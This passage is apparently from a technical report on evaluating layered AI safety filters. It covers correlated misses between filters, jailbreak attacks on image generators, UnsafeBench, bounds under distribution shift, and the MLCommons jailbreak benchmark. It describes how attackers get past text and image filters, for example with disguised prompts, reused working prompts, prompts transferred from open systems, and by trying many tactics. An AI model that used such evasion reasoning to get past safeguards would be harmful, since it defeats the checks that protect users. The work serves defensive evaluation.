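If two filters have miss rates of 10% and 5%, a correlation ρ of 0.4 between their misses gives a joint miss rate of 3.1%, about six times the 0.5% expected if the misses were independent. The highest possible correlation is 0.69, because two filters with different miss rates can't miss exactly the same prompts. At that correlation, the filter with the 10% miss rate catches nothing that the other misses, even though 0.69 may look moderate.

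Filters' misses can be correlated even if the filters have nothing in common, because some prompts are harder to recognise than others. Suppose one prompt in ten is well disguised. The weaker filter misses 82% of the disguised prompts and 2% of the rest, and the better filter misses 41% and 1%. Their overall miss rates are 10% and 5%. Even if the misses are independent within each group, both filters miss 3.4% of all prompts, and nearly all of those are disguised. Attackers who learn to send only disguised prompts would get past both filters about 34% of the time.

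The same problem affects upper confidence bounds. If two filters each stop all 520 prompts in a test, each has an upper bound of 0.57%. Multiplying the bounds gives about one in 31,000, which 520 prompts can't support. Without further evidence, the upper bound for the pair is still 0.57%.

When each filter misses some prompts, running both on the same prompts and counting the joint misses provides further evidence. For example, if one filter misses 52 of 520 independent prompts, the other misses 26, and 3 prompts get past both, the upper bound on the joint miss rate is about 1.5%, compared with 6.9% for the better filter alone. Counting joint misses requires logging every filter's verdict on every prompt, including prompts that an earlier filter has already blocked.

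### Measured overlap between filters

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) makes such a count for filters that check an AI agent's planned actions, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the filters should have blocked. The table also includes a case from Xin and colleagues where OpenAI's filter checked both the prompts and the answers in the TAP attack on Mistral-7B.

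| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Joint rate if independent | Highest possible | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models (Yang) | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a language model (Yang) | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 10.5% | 1.3% |
| One filter on prompt and answer (Xin and colleagues) | 29% and 66% | 19% | 29% | 28% |

Using the prompt filter to check the answers too stopped almost nothing more. Two different language models had less overlap in their misses, but still missed almost five times as many actions together as multiplying their separate miss rates would predict. Fixed rules and a language model missed actions almost independently. The rules match text patterns without using a model, so the two probably fail for different reasons. With 7 joint misses in 560, the upper bound on this pair's joint miss rate is 2.3%.

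These results don't cover attackers who adapt. Yang warns that somebody who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, which would leave the language model as the only barrier. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection from a domain they weren't written for.

Improving one filter may not improve the system. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule filter's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught none of the actions that had got past both the old rules and any combination of three language models. The score also depends on how an evaluator treats actions that a filter refers to a person. Counting these as misses instead of catches reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

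### Attacking the assembled system

Even a count of joint misses on shared prompts can't fully predict how the whole system will perform under attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and attacked them separately and together, using 100 harmful requests and three runs. One safeguard, a language model trained as a filter, provided nearly all of the protection, so they also tested the other six without it.

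Those six safeguards each let through between 65% and 75% of attacks when tested one at a time. Multiplying their rates would predict that 14% of attacks get past all six together, but the measured rate was 57%. The prediction is too low partly because each single test includes the generator's own refusals. Attacks on the unguarded generator failed 26% of the time, and multiplying the rates counts those failures six times.

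Alotaibi and Ahmed's own prediction was better. They counted the requests that had beaten all six safeguards in separate tests, which gave 47%. This was still 10 percentage points too low, probably because a request counted only if the attacker got lucky in all six tests, while an attack on the assembled system has to succeed only once. Even with the unguarded generator, two runs of the same attack often succeeded on different requests, with a correlation of only 0.62.

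Adding the seventh safeguard reduced the first attack's success rate to 2%, compared with 3% against that safeguard alone. A second attack method got past that safeguard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort, so the 3% depends as much on the first attack as on the safeguard.

Adding safeguards also increased the number of harmless requests the system refused. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 went unanswered with at least one of the seven safeguards when each ran alone. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that got an answer with each safeguard alone. Some safeguards change the prompt or the instructions that the generator receives, and these changes can together cause refusals that none causes alone. Developers therefore have to measure both attack success and false alarms on the system they will release, with its parts in their final order.

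### Three steps to an unsafe image

In an image generator, an attack has to pass the text filter, produce an unsafe picture, and then get that picture past an image filter:

attack success = chance of passing the text filter × chance of an unsafe image × chance of passing the image filter

Multiplying chances of 0.75, 0.4 and 0.2 gives 6% per attempt. This is correct as long as each chance is measured only on attempts that got through the previous step. It may be wrong if the image filter's miss rate comes from a test on other pictures, such as photographs or another generator's images.

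In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) measured two of these steps. They sent 150 attack prompts to six systems, each combining one of two text filters with one of three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The attack got past a small text classifier 75% of the time (95% interval 68% to 82%) and past ShieldGemma, a filter built on a language model, 49% of the time (41% to 57%). Of the prompts that passed, between 25% and 57% produced an unsafe image on the first try, according to one of the two automated judges.

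The six systems had no image filter, so the 0.2 is only an assumption. Applying it to the measured rates would give rates between 2.7% and 8.5% per attempt, depending on the text filter and the generator.

The small classifier's bypass rate was 75% with all three generators, because the classifier reads only the prompt. But 43% of the 150 prompts produced an unsafe image with one generator, 25% with another and 19% with the third. A developer who changes the generator can reuse the old bypass rate for the same prompts, but has to measure the other two steps again.

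An attack that often bypasses a filter doesn't necessarily produce many harmful images. Another attack in the comparison got past ShieldGemma more often than the first (59% of the time against 49%), but with the oldest version of Stable Diffusion it produced an unsafe image for only 9% of prompts, compared with 26% for the first. Changing the prompts to evade the filter had removed much of their harmful meaning.

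Li and colleagues found a similar gap on GPT-image-2, OpenAI's commercial service, whose safeguards are not public. All the prompts from one attack method passed the safeguards, but one judge found no unsafe images on the first try. The published percentages fit a sample of 45 prompts, so that judge's result gives an upper bound of 6.4% on the method's success rate. The other judge put the success rate at 13% on the same test.

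The choice of judge matters even more once a system has an image filter. If the evaluator uses one classifier as both filter and judge, the filter will block every picture that the judge would count as unsafe. The measured attack success rate will then be zero, even if people would consider some of the pictures that get through unsafe.

Developers who want an upper bound on the attack success rate should count the attempts that get through every step, instead of multiplying a bound for each step. Suppose that 113 of 150 prompts pass the text filter, 64 of those produce an unsafe image, and 13 of those images pass the image filter. The 13 successes in 150 attempts give an upper bound of about 13%. Multiplying separate bounds for the three steps gives about 18%, if each bound is set at a confidence level high enough for all three to hold together 95% of the time. The separate rates are still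 useful for deciding which step to improve.

### Repeated attempts and reused prompts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 46% chance (1 − 0.94^10) of at least one success. That is a reasonable forecast for ten unrelated prompts, but attackers often send the same prompt several times, and those attempts may not be independent.

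A fixed text filter always gives the same result for the same prompt, so only a prompt that passes the first check can succeed later. Such a prompt has an 8% chance of success per try (0.4 × 0.2). The overall chance of success within ten tries is 0.75 × (1 − 0.92^10), or 42%, and more tries cannot raise it above 75%.

This calculation still assumes that every prompt that passes is equally likely to produce an unsafe image, but in practice the likelihood varies widely between prompts. In Li and colleagues' tests with the small classifier and the oldest generator, 43% of prompts succeeded with one image and 50% with four. The second figure would have been 73% if the four images had been independent and all passing prompts equally effective. Some prompts apparently work almost every time and others almost never, so an evaluator should report the number of prompts and the number of images per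 prompt separately.

The average of 6% does not apply to an attacker who has already found a working prompt. In experiments with Stable Diffusion in 2023, prompts that had succeeded once passed text filters every time on reuse, but passed filters that examine the image only 59% to 72% of the time. The generator starts from different random noise on each run, so the same prompt produces a new picture, which the image filter may catch. Image filters are therefore a better defence against copied prompts than text filters, but not a strong one, since an attacker who succeeds on 65% of tries has an 88% chance of success within two tries.

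## UnsafeBench and image filters moved to generated images

An image filter's miss rate depends on the pictures it has to classify. Developers trained many early image filters on pictures from the web, then used them to screen the output of image generators, which can look quite different. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such filters work on both web and generated images. Its scores apply to the filters and generators of that time, but the same problem arises whenever developers reuse a filter's test results for a new generator.

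### Eleven categories and two sources

Qu and colleagues based their definition of an unsafe image on the 11 categories in OpenAI's content policy for its DALL·E image generator. They turned these into 158 search terms, with some examples added by a language model, and used them to search two image collections. The "real-world" images came from LAION-5B, which holds 5.85 billion captioned images from web pages. The AI-generated images came from Lexica, a public gallery, and most were made with Stable Diffusion.

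The searches returned 12,932 images. Two researchers labelled each image as safe, unsafe or unusable, and a third labelled the ones they disagreed on. After dropping the unusable images, they had 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe ones. The labellers agreed only moderately (a kappa score of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the filters' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

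UnsafeBench tested five conventional classifiers (Q16, MultiHeaded, NSFW_Detector, NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's own filter) and three general-purpose models that accept images (GPT-4V, LLaVA and InstructBLIP). It scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe images that are flagged). A perfect classifier scores 1. The table gives the results for Q16, the conventional classifier that covered the most categories, and GPT-4V, which had the best overall score.

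| Category | Q16, real-world | Q16, generated | GPT-4V, real-world | GPT-4V, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.641 | 0.336 | 0.556 | 0.254 |
| Harassment | 0.517 | 0.416 | 0.706 | 0.635 |
| Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 | 0.774 | 0.712 |
| Self-harm | 0.421 | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.613 |
| Sexual | not covered | not covered | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Shocking | 0.630 | 0.836 | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Illegal activity | 0.681 | 0.497 | 0.897 | 0.701 |
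| Deception | 0.762 | 0.384 | 0.827 | 0.422 |
| Political | 0.271 | 0.597 | 0.605 | 0.909 |
| Health | 0.144 | 0.615 | 0.405 | 0.621 |
| Spam | not covered | not covered | 0.718 | 0.171 |

For sexual content, NSFW_Detector's score fell from 0.783 on real-world images to 0.678 on generated ones, and NudeNet's fell from 0.650 to 0.596. Both were trained only on real-world images. The score for Stable Diffusion's filter also fell, from 0.833 to 0.727. The score for MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated images, rose from 0.692 to 0.815. These results suggest that a filter works best on the kind of image it was trained on.

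The other results are mixed. LLaVA and InstructBLIP scored higher on generated images overall, and GPT-4V's score barely changed (0.712 to 0.707). Q16 was trained only on real-world images, yet it scored higher on generated images in four categories and lower in five. GPT-4V's scores changed in the same direction as Q16's in all nine categories they share. Since the two classifiers work very differently, part of the change probably comes from the images in each category rather than the classifiers.

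F1 also rises with the share of unsafe images in a test. A classifier that catches 80% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones would score an F1 of 0.74 on the LAION images (36% unsafe) and 0.78 on the Lexica images (44% unsafe).

A developer needs the miss rate to bound residual risk, but Qu and colleagues give it only for hateful images. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of these and Q16 missed 30.6%. Q16 still had the higher F1 score because it wrongly flagged only 16.6% of the safe images, compared with 42.5% for GPT-4V. Both classifiers missed 58 of the same hateful images.

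### Noise, style and layout

Qu and colleagues attribute the drops to differences in image quality, style and layout. The generated images were noisier and more complex on average. Many showed unsafe content in an artistic style, and others combined several small pictures in a grid. When the researchers grouped the misclassified images by content, artistic pictures and grids appeared repeatedly among the generated images that filters had missed.

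UnsafeBench then tested style and layout directly. It took 40 real-world images that the filters had correctly flagged as sexual or violent, and made versions that looked increasingly like oil paintings and versions arranged in grids of 4, 9 and 16. It removed images whose content had changed, which left 17 originals and 153 variations. NSFW_Detector, NudeNet and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the style grew stronger and the grid larger. Some drop in accuracy was inevitable because the filters had classified every original correctly, but the increase in mistakes with larger changes is reasonable evidence that style and layout affect accuracy.

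The evidence on noise is weaker. Adding faint random noise to images left at least 94% of the classifiers' correct predictions unchanged, though stronger noise might have had more effect.

Qu and colleagues trained LLaVA further on 80% of their labelled images to build a better filter, PerspectiveVision. It scored 0.844 on the remaining 20%, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. On five outside datasets, they report averages of 0.836 for PerspectiveVision and 0.830 for GPT-4V, but the five printed scores average 0.815 for PerspectiveVision and 0.789 for GPT-4V. When they made small changes to the pixels, PerspectiveVision kept about 95% of its correct verdicts, compared with about 70% for LLaVA before the extra training.

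One of the outside datasets contained 800 images from several generators. PerspectiveVision scored 0.675 on it, down from 0.844 on familiar images. GPT-4V also fell, from 0.717 to 0.577, so most of PerspectiveVision's drop is probably because the test was harder. PerspectiveVision still beat GPT-4V, which suggests that training on generated images helps with other generators too.

### Newer generators and filters

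Stable Diffusion's filter now performs poorly. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) found that it agreed with human labels on only 59.0% of 400 generated images, compared with 89.2% for a moderation API.

Newer filters also miss many harmful images. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, October 2026) reports a test on 1,500 images from five open generators. At least four people rated each image, and the researchers counted even mildly harmful images as harmful. The miss rates below are for a blocking threshold of 0.5 on each filter's score.

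| Content | ShieldGemma | OpenAI Moderation API | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 79.9% | 69.6% | 29.3% |
| Violence | 62.8% | 31.4% | 36.6% |
| Self-harm | 41.5% | 85.1% | 35.1% |
| Hate speech | 44.0% | 95.7% | 93.2% |
| Stereotypes | 68.3% | 91.8% | 100% |

Some of these misses happened because the threshold was too high. OpenAI's filter missed 85% of self-harm images, but it would score a randomly chosen self-harm image above a randomly chosen other image about 95% of the time. A lower threshold would catch many more self-harm images but also cause some false alarms. ShieldGemma did no better than chance at scoring sexual images above others, so changing its threshold wouldn't help.

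Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the filters perform poorly because their developers trained them mainly on real-world images. This is a conjecture, because the researchers didn't test the filters on photographs. The next table uses their data for a rough comparison between generators. For prompts written to produce harmful content, it shows how often people found such content and how often OpenAI's filter flagged it. Few of the filter's flags were false alarms, so dividing the second figure by the first estimates the share of harmful images the filter caught.

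| Generator | Sexual: found by people | Flagged | Share caught | Violent: found by people | Flagged | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbsoluteReality | 54% | 45.8% | 85% | 84% | 19.6% | 23% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 50% | 32.6% | 65% | 96% | 76.8% | 80% |
| SDXL | 32% | 10.6% | 33% | 74% | 57.6% | 78% |
| SD 3.5 Large | 36% | 10.4% | 29% | 98% | 33.2% | 34% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 66% | 10.4% | 16% | 94% | 53.8% | 57% |

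The same filter caught about 85% of AbsoluteReality's sexual images but 16% of FLUX.1-dev's. For violence, it caught a smaller share of AbsoluteReality's images than of any other generator's. The human figures come from only 50 images per generator and type of prompt, but sampling error can't explain the gap between 85% and 16%. FLUX.1-dev's sexual images may have been milder, which would explain part of the gap. Either way, a miss rate measured on one generator's images would have been a poor predictor of the miss rate on another's.

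Filters also disagree about generated images. In *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of nearly 8 million generated images, while 14.7% were flagged by at least one of four filters. Without human labels, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from LlavaGuard missing unsafe images and how much comes from false alarms by the other filters.

The number of harmful images reaching the filter may be rising too. Friedrich and colleagues ran the same prompts through 17 open generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, and the share of images that LlavaGuard flagged rose by about 6 percentage points a year. A filter with a constant miss rate would then let more harmful images through.

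Detectors show a similar pattern in a related task, telling AI-generated images from authentic ones. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reports that detectors caught a smaller share of generated images each year from 2023 to 2025, while their false-alarm rate stayed fairly stable. A developer who monitored only false alarms would not have noticed the decline.

### Moving a bound to a new setting

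A developer who has measured a filter's miss rate on one set of images can sometimes calculate an upper bound for another set without testing again. Let P(x) be the probability that a harmful image in the old setting is x, and let Q(x) be the same probability in the new setting. Suppose that no image is more than W times as likely in the new setting as in the old:

Q(x) ≤ W × P(x) for every harmful image x

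The miss rate is the total probability of the images that the filter misses. Adding up both sides over those images gives

new miss rate ≤ W × old miss rate

If the old miss rate is 0.5% and W is 10, the new rate is at most 5%. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) proves a result of this kind for machine-learning models in general. If the 0.5% is a 95% upper confidence bound, then 5% is also a 95% upper confidence bound, provided that W is at most 10. Once W reaches 200, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

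The new rate reaches the bound only if the filter's misses are all among the images whose share grew the most. Suppose paintings make up 1% of the harmful images in a test and 20% in use, so W is 20. If the filter misses 40% of paintings and no photographs, its miss rate rises from 0.4% in the test to 8% in use, 20 times as high. If it misses 0.4% of paintings and 0.4% of photographs, the rate stays at 0.4%.

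A developer who knows the miss rate for each style can therefore replace the worst case with an estimate, by weighting each rate by that style's share of the images in deployment. Statisticians call this importance weighting. It works only if the test contains enough images of each style. A random sample of 520 images with 1% paintings would include about five paintings, and even if the filter caught all five, the upper bound on its miss rate for paintings would be 45%.

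The bound requires that the filter stays the same and that each image remains harmful or harmless in the new setting. Statisticians call a change covariate shift when inputs become more or less common but the right answer for each stays the same. Moving a filter to another country can break the second condition. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 prompts for scenes that look ordinary in most of the world but are offensive in one region, such as a gesture that is an insult only there. A language-model judge with no regional instructions rated their harm 0.82 points lower on a 10-point scale than one told to act as an expert on that region. Even if a filter receives exactly the same images in two countries, so that W is 1, its miss rate could be higher in one of them because more of the images count as harmful there.

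By contrast, a rise in the number of harmful images doesn't affect the miss rate if the images are of the same kind. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) separates changes in the share of a class from changes in what the class looks like for detectors of generated images. W has to cover only changes in what harmful images look like.

### How large W might be

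A developer can put a lower limit on W with any classifier that distinguishes new images from old ones. If the classifier flags a fraction a of the new images and a fraction b of the old ones, some images must be at least a/b times as likely in the new setting, so W is at least a/b. The best detector in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) distinguished generated images from real ones with 93.9% accuracy. If it was equally accurate on both, W is at least 0.939/0.061, or about 15. A bound of 0.5% from photographs would then become at least 7.7% for generated images. The detector was tested on images in general, so the figure for harmful images could differ.

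The developer needs an upper limit, which is much harder to obtain. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing research assumes the ratio is bounded or known exactly. Estimating the ratio from data isn't a dependable substitute, because corrections based on estimated ratios can be fragile even when the shift looks minor, according to *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025).

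W has no upper limit if the old test could never have contained a kind of image that appears in the new setting, because P(x) is zero for those images and no number multiplied by zero reaches a positive Q(x). A test made up entirely of single photographs provides no evidence about how the filter handles oil paintings or grids, since it could catch all of them or none and still get the same results on photographs. The guarantees in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) therefore require that everything possible in the new setting was also possible in the old one.

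If only a small share η of the new harmful images is of an entirely new kind, the developer can assume that the filter misses all of them:

new miss rate ≤ W × old miss rate + η

With W at 10, an old miss rate of 0.5% and η at 5%, the upper bound is 10%. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) likewise uses a separate term for the part of the new setting that lies outside the old one. The developer can't learn η from the old test, however, and it may be close to 100% for a new generator with its own styles.

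### Testing on a new sample

The alternative is to test the filter on harmful images from the new generator, which doesn't require knowing W. If the filter catches all of 299 independent images, the clean-test formula gives an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate. The images should be a random sample of the harmful ones the filter will receive, with one image per prompt.

Getting 300 harmful images means generating more than that, because many prompts don't produce the content they describe. In the tests by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 89% of prompts for violent images worked, but only 48% of those for sexual images and 35% of those for self-harm. At these rates, a developer would need to generate about 340 images to get 300 violent ones, 630 to get 300 sexual ones and 870 to get 300 showing self-harm, and people would have to label them all. The developer should also choose the sample before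 seeing the filter's verdicts.

Rejecting a bad filter takes far fewer images. A filter that misses 29% of harmful images, the lowest rate in the October 2026 test, has only about a 3% chance of catching ten in a row. A small pilot with a new generator would therefore usually show a large drop in detection before the developer paid for a full test.

### Attacks that transfer between systems

Moving a filter to a new generator changes the images but not the filter. This differs from attack transfer, in which an attacker finds prompts that work on one system, often an open one that allows unlimited practice, and then uses them on another whose filters may be unknown. A factor W estimated from ordinary use doesn't cover attack transfer, because attackers choose what to send. If they send only requests whose images the filter misses, the miss rate is 100%. For a filter that missed 0.5% of images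 in its test, W would have to be at least 200.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* that their attack, developed on open systems, also succeeded against another company's closed image service.

Frequent successes of this kind disprove any claim that such attacks rarely work. Suppose a developer claims that attackers who prepare their prompts elsewhere succeed at most 1% of the time. If three of ten such prompts succeed, the claim is almost certainly false, because the chance of three or more successes at a 1% rate is about one in 9,000. This holds even though the attacker knew nothing about the filters, because an attacker who did know about them could use the same prompts and might find better ones.

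Failed transfer is much weaker evidence, since a prompt may fail only because it exploits a quirk of the system it came from. In *RISE* (2026), two attack methods that succeeded more than 90% of the time on open systems never succeeded against the same company's service. The two studies used different attack methods, so their results don't contradict each other. But a tester who had tried only the two methods in *RISE* could have concluded that the service was safe from transferred attacks.

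Kaur's likelihood ratio shows that a transferred attack's success can be much stronger evidence than its failure. Suppose a transferred attack has a 20% chance of success against a weak system and a 1% chance against a strong one. A success multiplies the odds that the system is weak by 20, while a failure divides them by only 1.24. Ten independent failures would divide the odds by about 8, but ten failures of attacks developed on the same open system would probably divide them by less. To get stronger evidence, the developer has to let attackers work directly against the system it plans to release.

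## The MLCommons benchmark and filters across text, images, audio and video

Many products now accept a picture alongside a written question, or speech instead of typing, and test results for text may not apply to these inputs. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and researchers, has tested how well AI systems resist attacks that use written prompts or prompts combining text with a picture. Its AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark measures how much less often a system responds safely when the same requests are presented as attacks.

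### The resilience gap

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, define the benchmark's main measure as

resilience gap = share of safe responses to ordinary prompts − share of safe responses to attacked prompts

The "ordinary" prompts ask for something hazardous without using an attack technique. A program then rewrites each prompt with known attack techniques, and the same automated judge marks the responses to both versions as safe or unsafe. Because the test covers whole systems, the share of unsafe responses under attack is an attack success rate, not the bypass rate of a filter.

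Suppose that one system falls from 99% safe to 84% and another from 80% to 65%. Both have a gap of 15 points.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses to ordinary prompts | 1% | 20% |
| Unsafe responses to attacked prompts | 16% | 35% |
| Resilience gap | 15 points | 15 points |
| Unsafe responses per million hazardous prompts, if one in ten is an attack | 25,000 | 215,000 |

System B produces more than eight times as many unsafe responses as System A. The gap ranks systems by how much safety they lose under attack, but it doesn't bound the remaining risk, since a system that gives a harmful answer to every prompt has a gap of zero. To bound the risk, a developer needs the unsafe rate under attack. If each system's rate came from 1,200 independent attacked prompts, the 95% upper confidence bounds for attacks like those in the test would be about 18% for A and 37% for B.

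MLCommons also converts the scores into grades. Its results page for text, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, lists the boundaries between grades as 0.1%, 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3% unsafe responses. System A would fall from Very Good to Good and System B from Good to Fair. Every boundary except the first is a fixed multiple of a reference system's unsafe rate, which must have been about 15.4%. "Good" therefore means roughly as safe as the reference system, and a system can earn it even if more than one in five of its responses are unsafe. Goel and colleagues say the grades aren't an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

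### Version 0.5, October 2025

MLCommons took 1,200 prompts for the text test from its existing safety benchmark. The prompts for the image test came from the Multimodal Safety Test Suite, which pairs each of 200 pictures with two short texts, a request for advice ("Should I do this?") and a statement of intention.

| | Text prompts | Text with images |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 39 | 5 |
| Original prompts | 1,200 | 400 |
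| Hazard categories | 12 | 5 |
| Attack tactics | at least 19 | 2 |
| Safe responses, ordinary prompts | 79.89% | 83.25% |
| Safe responses, attacked prompts | 60.07% | 57.98% |
| Average resilience gap | 19.81 points | 25.27 points |
| Systems with a lower grade under attack | 35 | 3 |

MLCommons tested only open-weight models, which it picked from a public ranking by how easily its engineers could run them. It published the results without naming the models and kept the attacks confidential. The text attacks either wrapped the request in a template, such as a fictional scenario, or encoded it, for instance in a cipher or a less common language. The test left out attacks that use optimisation to search for a working prompt.

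It also left out conversations. Conley and Chang list AILuminate among the benchmarks that test only single messages. In their own tests, success rates for eight of 15 models differed by more than 15 points between single prompts and conversations. A resilience gap measured with single messages may therefore be of little use for predicting how a model handles an attacker who keeps talking.

The results by category show the same problem as the worked example. In the text test, sexual content had the smallest gap, at 6 points, but also the lowest share of safe responses under attack (53%), because only 59% were safe without an attack. In the image test, suicide and self-harm had the largest gap, at 30 points, but was still the safest category under attack. A developer who prioritized fixes by gap size would have chosen the wrong category to fix first in both tests.

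MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes the average loss for text with images as "even larger" than for text alone. The arithmetic is right, but the two tests used different prompts, systems and tactics, so the comparison doesn't show that adding an image makes systems easier to attack. One of the two image tactics lowered each system's share of safe responses by 3 to 20 points. The other got an unsafe response every time from one system and never from another. With both tactics weighted equally, an overall loss of 25 points means that the second tactic averaged a loss of 34 to 44 points. Without that tactic, the average loss would have been 6 to 17 points, less than the loss for text alone.

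Averaging over tactics also understates what a determined attacker could do. If 19 tactics produce unsafe responses 16% of the time on average, one of them could succeed every time while the other 18 average 11%. The attacker would use the one that always succeeds. An attacker could do better still by trying every tactic on the same request. If the tactics succeeded independently, each 16% of the time, at least one would work on 96% of requests. MLCommons records the result of every tactic on every prompt, so it could report the share of requests for which at least one tactic produced an unsafe response.

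### How much of the gap comes from the judge

Using one judge for both runs makes them easier to compare only if the judge is equally accurate in both. To choose a judge for the text test, Goel and colleagues compared five candidates on 921 labelled responses covering all the attack techniques. The one they chose missed 17.1% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. They considered this the best balance available, but not accurate enough for a finished benchmark.

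The measured rate of unsafe responses depends heavily on the choice of judge. If 20% of a system's responses were unsafe, the chosen judge would flag 40% of all responses. Another candidate would flag 4%, and a third, which flagged most safe responses, would flag 78%.

If a judge has the same error rates in both runs, it shrinks the gap between them but keeps the systems in the same order. Its false alarms cancel out in the subtraction, but the measured gap is only 53% of the true one (1 − 0.171 − 0.297), so a true gap of 15 points would appear as about 8.

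The published figures show that the judge's error rates differed between the two runs. A judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of safe responses, and flags unsafe ones even more often, must flag at least 29.7% of responses overall. This judge flagged only 20.1% of the responses to ordinary prompts, so its false-alarm rate on those must have been lower. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from extra false alarms under attack.

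The size of that part depends on the judge's error rates. If the rates of 29.7% and 17.1% hold for the attacked prompts, the correction used earlier for FAR.AI's leaderboard gives a true unsafe rate under attack of about 19%. If the judge made no errors on ordinary prompts, the unsafe rate there would be 20%, and the attacks would seem to have had no effect. That's implausible, since all but one of the tactics cut at least one system's safe share by more than 30 points. If the judge instead wrongly flagged 15% of safe responses to ordinary prompts and missed 17.1% of unsafe ones, the true gap would be about 12 points. The labelled responses may also have been harder to judge than typical ones, which would make both error rates too high and the correction too strong. MLCommons would have to measure the judge's errors separately in each run to settle this.

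For text with images, the judge missed 5.5% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 9.0% of safe ones. These rates are much better, but they come only from ordinary prompts, so the judge's accuracy under attack is unknown. The judge also had an easier task, because every question followed one of two templates and any encouragement counted as unsafe.

### Version 0.7, February 2026

The next version has no new scores. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that nobody had analysed the judge's reliability separately for each type of attack. Without that analysis, they say, the results can't support strong claims about a system's robustness, and publishing a comparison could mislead readers.

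Version 0.7 instead sorts attacks by how they work. It has four families:

- Perturbation changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in another representation.
- Overt carriers put the request inside an open instruction to ignore the rules, or inside a role or story.
- Composition and ordering builds the request out of fragments or rearranges its parts.

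Each family has subtypes, and every attack prompt must belong to exactly one of them. This lets an evaluator report each family separately and distinguish a safer system from an easier test. Suppose a system gives unsafe responses to 10% of perturbation attacks and 50% of encoding attacks. On a test with equal numbers of each, its overall unsafe rate would be 30%. If next year's test has four perturbation attacks for every encoding attack, the rate will fall to 18%, although the system hasn't changed.

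MLCommons (2026) says that version 0.7 is not a benchmark release, and lists prompts with images among future extensions. MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still listed version 0.5 as the draft release. The scores from October 2025 are therefore best read as results from a trial of the method.

### What breaks when the modality changes

The simplest way to use a text filter on speech or pictures is to convert them into text first, with a transcript or a written description. The filter then works only if the conversion keeps whatever made the input harmful. A transcript leaves out tone of voice and background sounds, and a description may leave out the one detail that matters. Let e be the share of harmful inputs that lose this information, and assume that the filter misses all of them. Then

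new miss rate ≤ e + (1 − e) × miss rate on text

If a clean test of 520 text prompts gives a bound of 0.57% and e is 10%, the new bound is 10.5%. Almost all of it comes from the conversion, which the text test didn't cover. The formula assumes that the converted texts resemble the test prompts. If they don't, the developer also needs the factor W from the discussion of generated images.

MLCommons' image judge reads a human-written description of each picture instead of the picture itself, because many models in earlier tests had misunderstood the images. A product filter that works the same way has to rely on automatic descriptions, so its error rates may be higher than the judge's. Attackers can also put forbidden text inside the picture, where a filter that checks only the typed message won't find it.

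Some text and images are harmful only in combination. Goel and colleagues give the example of a picture of a bleach container with the question "Should I drink this?" Each is harmless alone, so a text filter and an image filter that work separately should pass both. A text filter that blocked the question would also block it when the picture showed a glass of water. Checking the answer doesn't help if the output filter sees only the words "Yes, go ahead". Two filters that each have a miss rate of zero on their own kind of input could still miss every case like this, so their separate test results place no upper limit on the miss rate for combinations.

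Generators also have trouble with combinations of image and text. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on cases that require both the picture and the text, and on text-only versions of the same cases. The models consistently did worse with the pictures. This comparison is better evidence about modality than the two MLCommons averages, because the cases match. The models also tended to follow the text when it conflicted with the picture. *USB* (2026) found that 22 models were especially vulnerable to risks in images alone or in combinations of image and text.

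Making a system more cautious isn't a full solution, because it can also refuse more borderline requests. In *VLSU*, Palaskar et al. (2026) changed the instructions for Gemini 1.5, an older Google model, so that it would stop refusing borderline requests with images. Refusals of these fell from 62.4% to 10.4%, but refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 90.8% to 53.9%, so the share of unsafe requests it didn't refuse rose fivefold. An upper bound on that share measured under the original instructions would not have held under the new ones.

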